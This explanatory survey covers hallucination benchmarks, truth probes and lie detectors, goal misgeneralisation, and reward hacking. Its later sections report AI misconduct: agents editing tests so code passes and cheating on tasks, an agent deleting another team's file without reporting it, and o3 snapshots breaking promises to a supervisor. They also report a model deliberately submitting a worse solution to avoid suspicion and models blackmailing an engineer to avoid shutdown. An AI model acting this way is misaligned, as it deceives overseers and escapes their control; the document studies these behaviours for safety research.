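Granite's collapse into constant abstention at *r* = 0.3 is an example of a shortcut in a reward. Before training, it got 46.8% of the questions right and 53.2% wrong, so answering everything would score about −0.06 per question. Abstaining on everything scores 0.3 and requires no judgement about which questions it can answer. Qwen started at 67.5% right, so answering everything would score 0.35, slightly more than constant abstention, and it learned to abstain selectively. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right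 answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%, so nearly half of its new abstentions replaced right answers.

The reward alone didn't teach Granite to abstain on open-ended mathematics problems, because it had almost never written "I don't know" before training, and reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour that doesn't occur. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell from 50% to 26%, and right answers from 50% to 35%. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

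### How often current models hallucinate

Models have become much better at recalling facts. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions, where a model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The company later reported that GPT-5.5 got 57% right with a net score of 20, so it got 37% wrong. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right with a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong.

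The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model *didn't* get right. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is about 57%, so when it lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than not. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. A model with only 1.7 billion weights comes next with 8%, which shows that a model can have a low rate without having much knowledge. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can safely answer "I don't know" to any question in the language, whereas a model that has learned some Māori has to judge which questions it can answer.

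Web search makes models hallucinate less, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in three-turn conversations that start from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search did so in 38.2%. These models date from around the start of 2026, and the recall scores suggest that their successors would do better.

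Models state falsehoods much less often when they have the facts in front of them. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models analyse databases and counted findings that didn't follow from the data. Most models had none, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 4%. Some of the errors occurred when a query of hospital records returned only part of a patient's medication list. The models added other drugs that usually go with the diagnosis, which is the kind of guess a system trained on correlations would make.

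Language models also state falsehoods when they write code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) examined the software packages that five models mentioned in this setting and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that don't exist. None of these percentages can be compared directly with the others, because they are shares of different things: questions, replies, findings and package names.

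### Is hallucination inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Their proof lists all possible models and all possible questions in order, then defines the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. They also point to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish running. Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program, so any model that always answers yes or no must be wrong infinitely often.

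These proofs establish that no model can answer everything correctly. A model could still avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer, an option the proofs leave out because they treat every output as an answer. Mohsin and colleagues regard a refusal as a different kind of failure, incompleteness. If one accepts incompleteness, hallucination is easy to avoid. Kalai and colleagues describe a system with a fixed database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but hardly anyone would want to use it. In practice, avoiding wrong answers means giving up some right ones, and Jha's results show that small models can lose many right answers for each wrong one avoided.

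Kalai's bound applies only to calibrated models, so it predicts errors after pretraining but does not establish what post-training can achieve. It also assumes that facts are completely arbitrary, whereas real facts often have partial patterns. For example, a model that has never seen someone's year of birth can narrow it down from the person's first name or job. This would lower the error rate but make the remaining errors more convincing.

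The theory doesn't cover falsehoods that people repeat, because it assumes that the training text has no errors. Real text contains many popular myths and conspiracy theories. Unlike the missing birthday, a myth may appear thousands of times, so counting one-off facts doesn't help predict these errors, and a model that learned the text well will state the myth with high probability. Post-training has reduced some of these errors, because raters and answer keys supply corrections that the text lacks. Where the model hasn't been corrected, an open rubric won't help, because a model that gives a myth a 95% chance of being true will state it even at a penalty of 9, where the threshold for answering is 90%.

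## Does a model hold any internal record of what is true?

A model can write a popular myth as fluently as a fact, so the text gives no sign that anything is wrong, but the computation behind it might. Nguyen and colleagues found that a small classifier reading part of a model's internal activity could identify when to abstain better than the model did. Other researchers have asked whether, when a model states a falsehood, its internal activity carries information that the statement is false.

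### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations alone, without access to the text.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. The procedure is short:

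1. Give each statement to the model and record the activations at the full stop, where information from the whole sentence is available. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers, this gives 4,096 numbers per layer.
2. Use 1,116 of the statements for training and set aside 478.
3. Train a probe with one weight per number to predict whether a statement is true.
4. Test it on the statements set aside.

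Training the probe doesn't change the language model. Researchers call the probe's list of weights a truth direction, because moving the model's activations in that direction makes the probe rate a statement as more likely to be true.

A toy version has two numbers instead of 4,096. Suppose one is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while the other is +2 if the city and country often appear together in print and −2 if they don't:

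| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +2 |
| Zagreb is in Japan | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +2 |
| Zagreb is not in Japan | +1 | −2 |

One way to build a probe is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. Doing this with only the two statements without "not" gives weights of 2 and 4. The probe then scores "Zagreb is not in Japan" at 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and classifies it as false, and it classifies "Paris is not in France" as true. With all four statements in the training set, the associations cancel, the weights become 2 and 0, and the probe classifies all four correctly.

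The toy model encoded what was true, but the badly trained probe relied mostly on something else. Like any other classifier, a probe can learn a shortcut, so its successes are hard to interpret.

### The first probes and the word "not"

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) tested probes using 6,084 statements on six topics. Each probe was trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for another. Asking the first model directly, with a few labelled examples, gave about 54%.

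They suggest that information about truth helps with prediction. A document that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is more likely to mention a misconception next than one that says the Earth orbits the sun. A model can still write a false sentence, because it commits to one token at a time. In one of their examples, a model has written that Tiztoutine is a town "in the republic of". The town is in Morocco, a kingdom, so no correct ending is left, and the model writes "Niger".

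Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to find truth without any labels. Their method takes a statement and its negation and trains a probe to give them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimise

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1, and the second is small when either probability is near zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a total of 0.25, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.0025. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

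Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt both methods on a larger model. Probes like Azaria and Mitchell's got 81% to 83% of scientific facts right, but only 37% to 41% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the same facts without "not" to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies, raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

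The label-free probes reached a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In the model's last layer, they gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. They had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the formula perfectly. Burns and colleagues had included a step to prevent this, but it didn't work on these sentences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) likewise found that label-free methods could pick up a prominent feature other than knowledge.

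Better training data can fix the problem with "not". Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection, which they compare to the cows and camels, is that the statements people can label confidently tend to be widely believed and easy to check. On those statements, a probe that detects "true and commonly believed" would get the same score as one that detects truth. The two would differ on disputed questions, where a truth detector would be most useful but nobody has reliable labels to test it with.

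### True, likely or commonly believed

A rival explanation, which is easier to test, is that probes detect how *likely* a piece of text is. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained comparison probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. The probes did well on statements about Spanish vocabulary, where likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on sets where the likelier statements tended to be false.

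Truth probes did better. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion weights, probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller got more than 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements right. It is hard to see how they could do that by detecting associations between numbers. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, though, that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't be used to separate truth from common belief. Myths could be used for this, because they are widely believed but false.

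### Do the probes carry over?

Whether a probe handles negation seems to depend on the model and the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that the language model matters more than the type of probe, and tested this on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Poulis and colleagues then trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain city statements ranked nearly all the negated ones backwards, as in the toy example. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both kinds of statement. This doesn't fully explain the probe failures Levinstein and Herrmann found, which came from the last few layers of an older model.

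Probes have more difficulty with statements that take several steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on these, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different form. Probes had similar difficulty with arithmetic involving two or three operations. The largest model tested had 9 billion weights, and none of the models wrote out its reasoning.

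Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a 70-billion-weight model on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of the five worked well on the others. The researchers also collected cases of flattery. They asked the model a science question, asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and gave a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. These probes scored about 0.55 on the flattery cases. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each of them, so the model did carry a usable signal, but finding it required including flattery in the training data.

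Post-training made that signal harder to find. Probes trained on facts, definitions, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on the flattery cases before post-training and 0.62 after it.

Probes can also fail when models role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight earlier probes it tested failed, particularly at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character.

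In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 31 models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion weights. When a prompt led the models to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they otherwise appeared to believe, every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse. A judge that read the models' written reasoning still reached 82%, partly because Cooney had used that same reasoning to verify those apparent beliefs.

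Training a model to give wrong answers doesn't always prevent a probe from finding the right ones. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studied "quirky" models, fine-tuned to make mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, and found that their middle layers usually still represented the right answer. How a model comes to state falsehoods evidently affects whether a probe can detect them, and developers won't always know how a particular model came to do so.

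### When a surname supplies the answer

A model that has switched to a user's wrong answer may still represent the right one internally. But if it never learned the right answer and a strong correlation led it to a wrong one, it may have no internal sign of the error. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* by controlling the strength of the correlation.

The experiment used 20,000 invented people, each with a date and city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and an employer's city. Small language models were trained on descriptions of 10,000 of these people, with each description worded in 50 ways. A setting ρ, between 0 and 1, controlled how strongly surnames predicted the other details. Each detail followed from the surname with probability ρ (a surname ending in "kov" might go with a Russian birthplace, for example) and was random otherwise.

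Suppose there are 100 possible cities. At ρ = 0, a model asked about a stranger can do no better than assign each city a probability of 1%, and its uncertainty is easy to detect. At ρ = 0.9, it should assign the city linked to the stranger's surname a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/100, or 90.1%. The model can then be almost as confident about a stranger as about someone in its training data.

To test detectors, Wang and colleagues asked the model for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of invented people made by changing those people's middle names. Each detector had to tell the two groups apart. Some measured how low a probability the model assigned to its own words or how widely it spread its probabilities, another used its attention patterns, and another was a probe. Several worked well at ρ = 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and most failed at ρ = 0.9. The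 same happened when the researchers added the invented people to the training of an existing model with 1.7 billion weights.

Training models to answer "I don't know" about people who weren't in their training data also worked less well as the correlation grew. The models more often answered when they should have refused, and they recalled fewer facts about people who were in the data. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million.

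Nobody can set ρ for a commercial model, so the researchers used Wikipedia instead. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models SimpleQA questions, ten times each. For each question, they took all the Wikipedia articles that mentioned the names in either the question or the model's usual answer, and calculated the share that mentioned both. When this overlap was higher, the models reported more confidence and gave the same answer more often. On the two smaller models, whose activations the researchers could read, all the detectors got worse as overlap rose. In the highest-overlap group of five, most detectors were barely better than chance.

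One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered "Association for Computing Machinery". The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, about eight times its overlap with the right answer.

Wikipedia overlap is a rough measure, and a model may have learned more about names that often occur together, which would justify some of the extra confidence. In the invented data, too, a guess made from the surname with 90% confidence would be right for about 90% of real members of that population, so the confidence is reasonable on average. But the detectors can't distinguish a remembered fact from a good guess, so they miss the person called "kov" who was born in Lisbon.

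Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this for an idealised learner. In one region of the data the pattern gives the right label 99% of the time, and elsewhere labels are random. A learner that generalises well scores new cases in the first region near 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so a confidence threshold below that won't flag any of them, including the roughly 1% where the pattern is wrong. A learner that only memorised its training data would be easy to check but useless on new cases. The proof covers a simpler method that approximates extremely wide networks, so it is a reason to expect the problem in language models but doesn't prove they have it.

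### Carrying, using and aiming at truth

"The model knows it's false" can mean that the model carries information about truth, that it uses this information when answering, or that it aims at truth. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about shares. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. A probe can likewise extract accurate answers that don't affect what the model writes. To show that a model carries information about truth, a probe has to distinguish true statements from false ones even when it can't rely on how likely the text is, how widely it is believed or how it is worded. Probes of larger models pass much of this test on simple facts, but they may still be detecting what is commonly believed rather than what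 is true.

To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change its activations and see whether its answer changes. Marks and Tegmark had models label statements about Spanish vocabulary TRUE or FALSE and shifted the activations along a truth direction. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 meant no change and about 1 meant a complete reversal. In the 13-billion-weight model, one direction scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse. The direction from another kind of probe, trained on the same statements and about as accurate, scored only 0.33 and 0.52. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe detects. It is puzzling that the likelihood direction scored 0.70 and 0.54.

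Labelling statements as true or false is also different from answering questions. Ying and colleagues intervened along these directions in an 8-billion-weight model as it answered ordinary factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, but the direction that worked for every kind of truth lowered them by about 7%. A direction that is good for labelling statements may therefore be a poor way to make a model more truthful.

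Evidence that a model aims at truth has to come from cases where another incentive, such as a user's approval or a reward for guessing, conflicts with that aim. The model would need to keep giving the true answer, or take steps to find it, in many such cases. Some models switched to a user's wrong answer, which is evidence against such an aim, at least in those models.

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who pay attention to the truth to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that "bullshit" describes chatbots better than "hallucination" does, because they produce convincing text without concern for its truth. Murray Shanahan had earlier argued that a bare language model has no notion of truth, since it only models which words follow which.

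Levinstein and Herrmann reply to Shanahan that predicting words may be easier for a system that tracks what is true. Goldstein and Levinstein also deny that next-word training implies a model has no representation of the world. (Games and maps offer cleaner tests of whether it has one.) But these replies don't refute Frankfurt's point, because a bullshitter may know the truth and still not care about it.

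Post-training offers a better reason to doubt that models are indifferent to truth. When rewards depend on correct answers, a model's behaviour comes to depend on truth wherever graders can check it, though elsewhere it may come to depend on what graders believe. Frankfurt's term "bullshit" also probably doesn't fit something without purposes, since people don't apply it to a printed table of capital cities, which has no concern for truth either.

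### What search and tools change

A model without tools can't respond to anything that happened after its training. If a country moves its capital, the model's weights and answer stay the same. With a search engine, the model can update its answer by reading a page that reports the change. A search could also find Adve's election to the Academy, which the model had missed because of the association with her profession.

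A model with search must still choose a query, recognise the right person, and decide which page to trust. If it trusts whatever most pages say, it will repeat the myths it learned in training. Even a good source helps only if the model reports it accurately, and models with search still hallucinated often in the HalluHard conversations.

Some tools give a more direct check. A calculator returns the right product even if people often get it wrong in print, and a program that calls a non-existent software package normally fails to run. But if someone has since published a package under the invented name, perhaps with malicious code inside, the program may run without an error. The model would then need to check who published the package, but a successful run doesn't show that this check is needed.

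## Does a model have goals, and does it grasp what people want?

A model that runs a search, discards a doubtful page and tries another query seems to be pursuing a goal. Whether it has a goal of its own is a separate question from whether it grasps what its user wants. A con artist grasps what the victim wants but has different aims. A thermostat has a goal in a thin sense, if a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour reliably brings about across varied circumstances. It keeps a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and open windows, but it has no information about anyone's comfort.

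### Text, characters and predictions

Some people hold that a pretrained language model has no goals because it only continues text. Their best argument is based on how pretraining scores the model. The document already exists, so a guess about one token can't change the next one, and the loss doesn't reward steering the text anywhere. For example, a system that wanted to win would continue the record of a chess game between two beginners with a strong move, but a model that predicts well gives a high probability to a blunder, because a beginner probably played one.

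People with goals wrote the text that a model learns from, and predicting what a detective in a novel will do next takes some information about what the detective wants. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, attributes the goals to the characters that a model plays. Its example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the questions and finally names one. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never settled on one at the start. On this account, many characters likewise fit the conversation so far, and each new token narrows the range.

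On this view, a chatbot that begs not to be switched off is playing a part familiar from science fiction, and it need not have any wish to survive. Shanahan and colleagues don't find this very comforting, because a chatbot playing a part can still send real messages if it has access to email.

Some recent evidence fits the role-play account. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers suspect the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to how AIs behave in fiction.

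The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a system's goals without looking for them inside it. We could predict a chess computer's next move by tracing its circuits, but it is far quicker to assume that it wants to win and work out its best move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in detail this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

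Critics object that this makes it too easy to say that something has goals. Dennett anticipated this objection with the example of a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay where it is. We would be right that it stays put, but we could already predict that without giving it a desire. A goal is worth ascribing only if it lets us predict something that a simpler description doesn't.

By that standard, the pretrained model in the chess example does not want to win, because we would predict the wrong moves if we assumed it did. We predict its moves better by assuming it will write what this sort of player would do. So Dennett's view gives no reason to reject the other two views in the case of a bare text predictor.

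### What reinforcement learning changes

Pretraining scores each token against an existing document, but reinforcement learning scores results. A coding agent may read files, edit them, run the program and start again, over hundreds of steps, before it gets a reward for passing the tests. Training then makes the steps that led to the reward more likely. The useful steps vary from task to task, but the successful attempts all end with the tests passing, so this kind of training is a good way to produce a goal in the thin sense.

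The goal a model learns may not be the intended one. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 when its code passes the tests, and it can either fix a bug or edit the tests so that they pass. Its fixes work 40% of the time, so fixing earns 0.4 on average, while editing the tests always earns 1. At first it edits the tests in 5% of its attempts. In a simplified form of reinforcement learning, each round multiplies the probability of each strategy by e^(step size × average reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With a step size of 1, the odds of editing the tests grow by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.82, every round. The agent edits the tests in 51% of its attempts after five rounds and in more than 95% after ten.

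A 2026 agent that finds one tool blocked will often try another, and when a test fails it will change the program and run the test again. We can predict this by assuming that the agent is trying to finish the task. If we assume only that it continues text, we will have a hard time predicting which text. The agent does still produce one token at a time, but a chess computer only does arithmetic, and "it wants to win" still predicts its moves. "No goals" is therefore a reasonable description of a pretrained predictor but a poor one of such an agent. These experiments don't address whether the agent *feels* anything like wanting.

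### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration that a system can learn the wrong goal uses a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The level ends if the character hits an obstacle or 1,000 steps pass. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

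Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels of this kind, with the coin always at the right-hand end next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it competently. When they then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level.

The agent had kept its skills, since it still jumped over obstacles and crossed levels it had never seen. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They call it goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent competently pursues something other than what the designers intended. As with Hans's carrots, the rewards fitted either goal. The coin was at the end of every training level, so whether we said the agent wanted the coin or wanted to reach the end, we would have predicted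 the same behaviour until somebody moved the coin.

The number of coins an agent collects may not show whether it is seeking them. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels, and its agent collected the relocated coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding lava and monsters. When it missed the coin, it kept moving right.

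Varying the coin's position across training levels fixes this particular failure. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ignored the coin less often when more training levels had it in a random place. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough to make the agent go after coins anywhere in new levels. The arithmetic is the same as for exceptions to a shortcut. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in one training level in ten, and an agent heading for the end bumps into it in 55% of those levels. Heading for the end then earns an average of 0.955 per level instead of 1, and the agent can earn the missing 0.045 only by responding to the coin.

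### Pleasing the grader

In each training task, a language model is rewarded when a grader approves of its work. The model could learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do what it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the latter reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

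Adding varied tasks separated them in CoinRun but may not do so here. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward on every new task, so training has nothing to correct. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

They could have described the grader's tastes in the prompt, but a capable model might have recognised a test. Instead they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one version of this fictional world, OpenAI's grader favours one way of writing a loop in Python and users favour another. In the opposite version the two preferences change places. Both preferences are needed, because a model told only about the grader might reasonably infer that users like the same thing.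 If R(grader *f*, users not *f*) is how often a model uses style *f* after the first set of documents, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader *f*, users not *f*) − logit R(grader not *f*, users *f*)

where logit *R* is ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, researchers first trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader, perhaps because that model had learned its role least well.

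They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Later snapshots sided with the grader more, while their handling of conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

A more serious version of the test had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though it needed the tool to finish its task. These documents set finishing tasks against honesty:

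| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Belief about the grader roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by nearly 70. The late snapshot had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. They showed that when it was honest, its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted. These results do not cover the o3 that OpenAI released, which did have safety training.

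Models that had learned to cheat for reward were also more sensitive to the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred loop style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after such training. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Højmark and colleagues note that the measure doesn't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

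### How often agents cheat

Reward hacking means getting a good score in a way the designers would reject. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks, averaging the share of runs across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of program files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

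Cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The estimates are rough (the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between models of the same period is wide enough to show that training agents with rewards doesn't always make them cheat often. It's unclear from the rates why a model cheats, since an agent that deletes the wrong file may be pursuing a score or following a crude rule for freeing up space.

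A model that rarely cheats in one setting may cheat more often in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely did so alone. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

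Agents that cheat on a task often understand it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both went beyond its task and tried to conceal something. Concealment is hard to explain unless the agent had some information about what the user would object to.

### Reasoning about other minds

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want *theory of mind*, and they often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In a typical story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. The child is then asked what Sam thinks is in the bag.

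In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved 93% of such tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still answered that Sam expected chocolate. It gave the same answer when Sam couldn't read. The original puzzle is common in print, and a model that had learned "the label differs from the contents, so answer with the label" would pass it without representing what Sam can see.

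Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), used stricter scoring. To solve a task, a model had to answer correctly on the false-belief story, on control stories in which the character knew the truth, and on versions of all these stories with the contents and label swapped. The GPT-3.5 model's score fell to 20%, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. Much of the early success evidently came from a shortcut, but GPT-4 did much better even when that shortcut no longer worked.

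Later tests found other gaps. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), by James Strachan and colleagues, compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs and hints, but did badly at spotting a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. When the researchers asked which explanation was more *likely*, GPT-4 chose correctly, so its earlier errors came from avoiding a firm answer rather than from missing the point. In one story from *SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu and colleagues, a shopper picks up a sealed tin of mouldy crisps. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that characters in such stories didn't know about the problem, but correctly predicted what they would do next only about half the time.

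These models are several generations old, and puzzles are only indirect evidence of how a system treats its users and overseers. The way recent models behave while carrying out tasks is more informative. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also describe GPT-5.5 recognising that a choice between users and the grader was probably a test, and siding with users. In one of their promise-breaking runs, which they picked as an example, the o3 snapshot recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that unit tests would decide its grade, then made the promise and broke it.

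A model can therefore have the right information about what its developers want and still act against their wishes. None of this proves that models grasp intent reliably. A model may infer what an examiner wants because its training data included thousands of examples of examiners, and still misread an unusual request from a user.

### What earns approval

People like to hear that they are right, so a model that learns from their ratings may learn to flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. Approval is correlated with help because a useful answer usually pleases the person who asked, but a useful answer that is unwelcome may get a low rating.

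An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 made the problem obvious. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes extreme flattery and encouragement of impulsive actions and negative emotions. OpenAI had tested the model before release, but this behavior came to light through users' reports. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in small-scale trials had seemed to like the new model, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

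Invented numbers show how a modest change of this sort can reverse what training favours. Suppose a frank answer to a bad business plan scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* in the total reward and quality has 1 − *w*, then

frank = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

flattering = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

Flattery earns more reward than frankness once *w* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.5 crosses that threshold, even though the two components of the reward haven't changed and neither is unreasonable by itself.

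A sycophantic model does pick up on what people want, but it responds to the wishes reflected in their ratings. In the business plan example, it responds to the owner's wish for praise but not to their wish to avoid bankruptcy.

### Do trained values carry over?

Developers can train a model not to flatter, cheat or blackmail, but they can't train it on every situation where it might. Kutasov and colleagues tested which kinds of training carried over to new situations. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs across three fictional dilemmas, which gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

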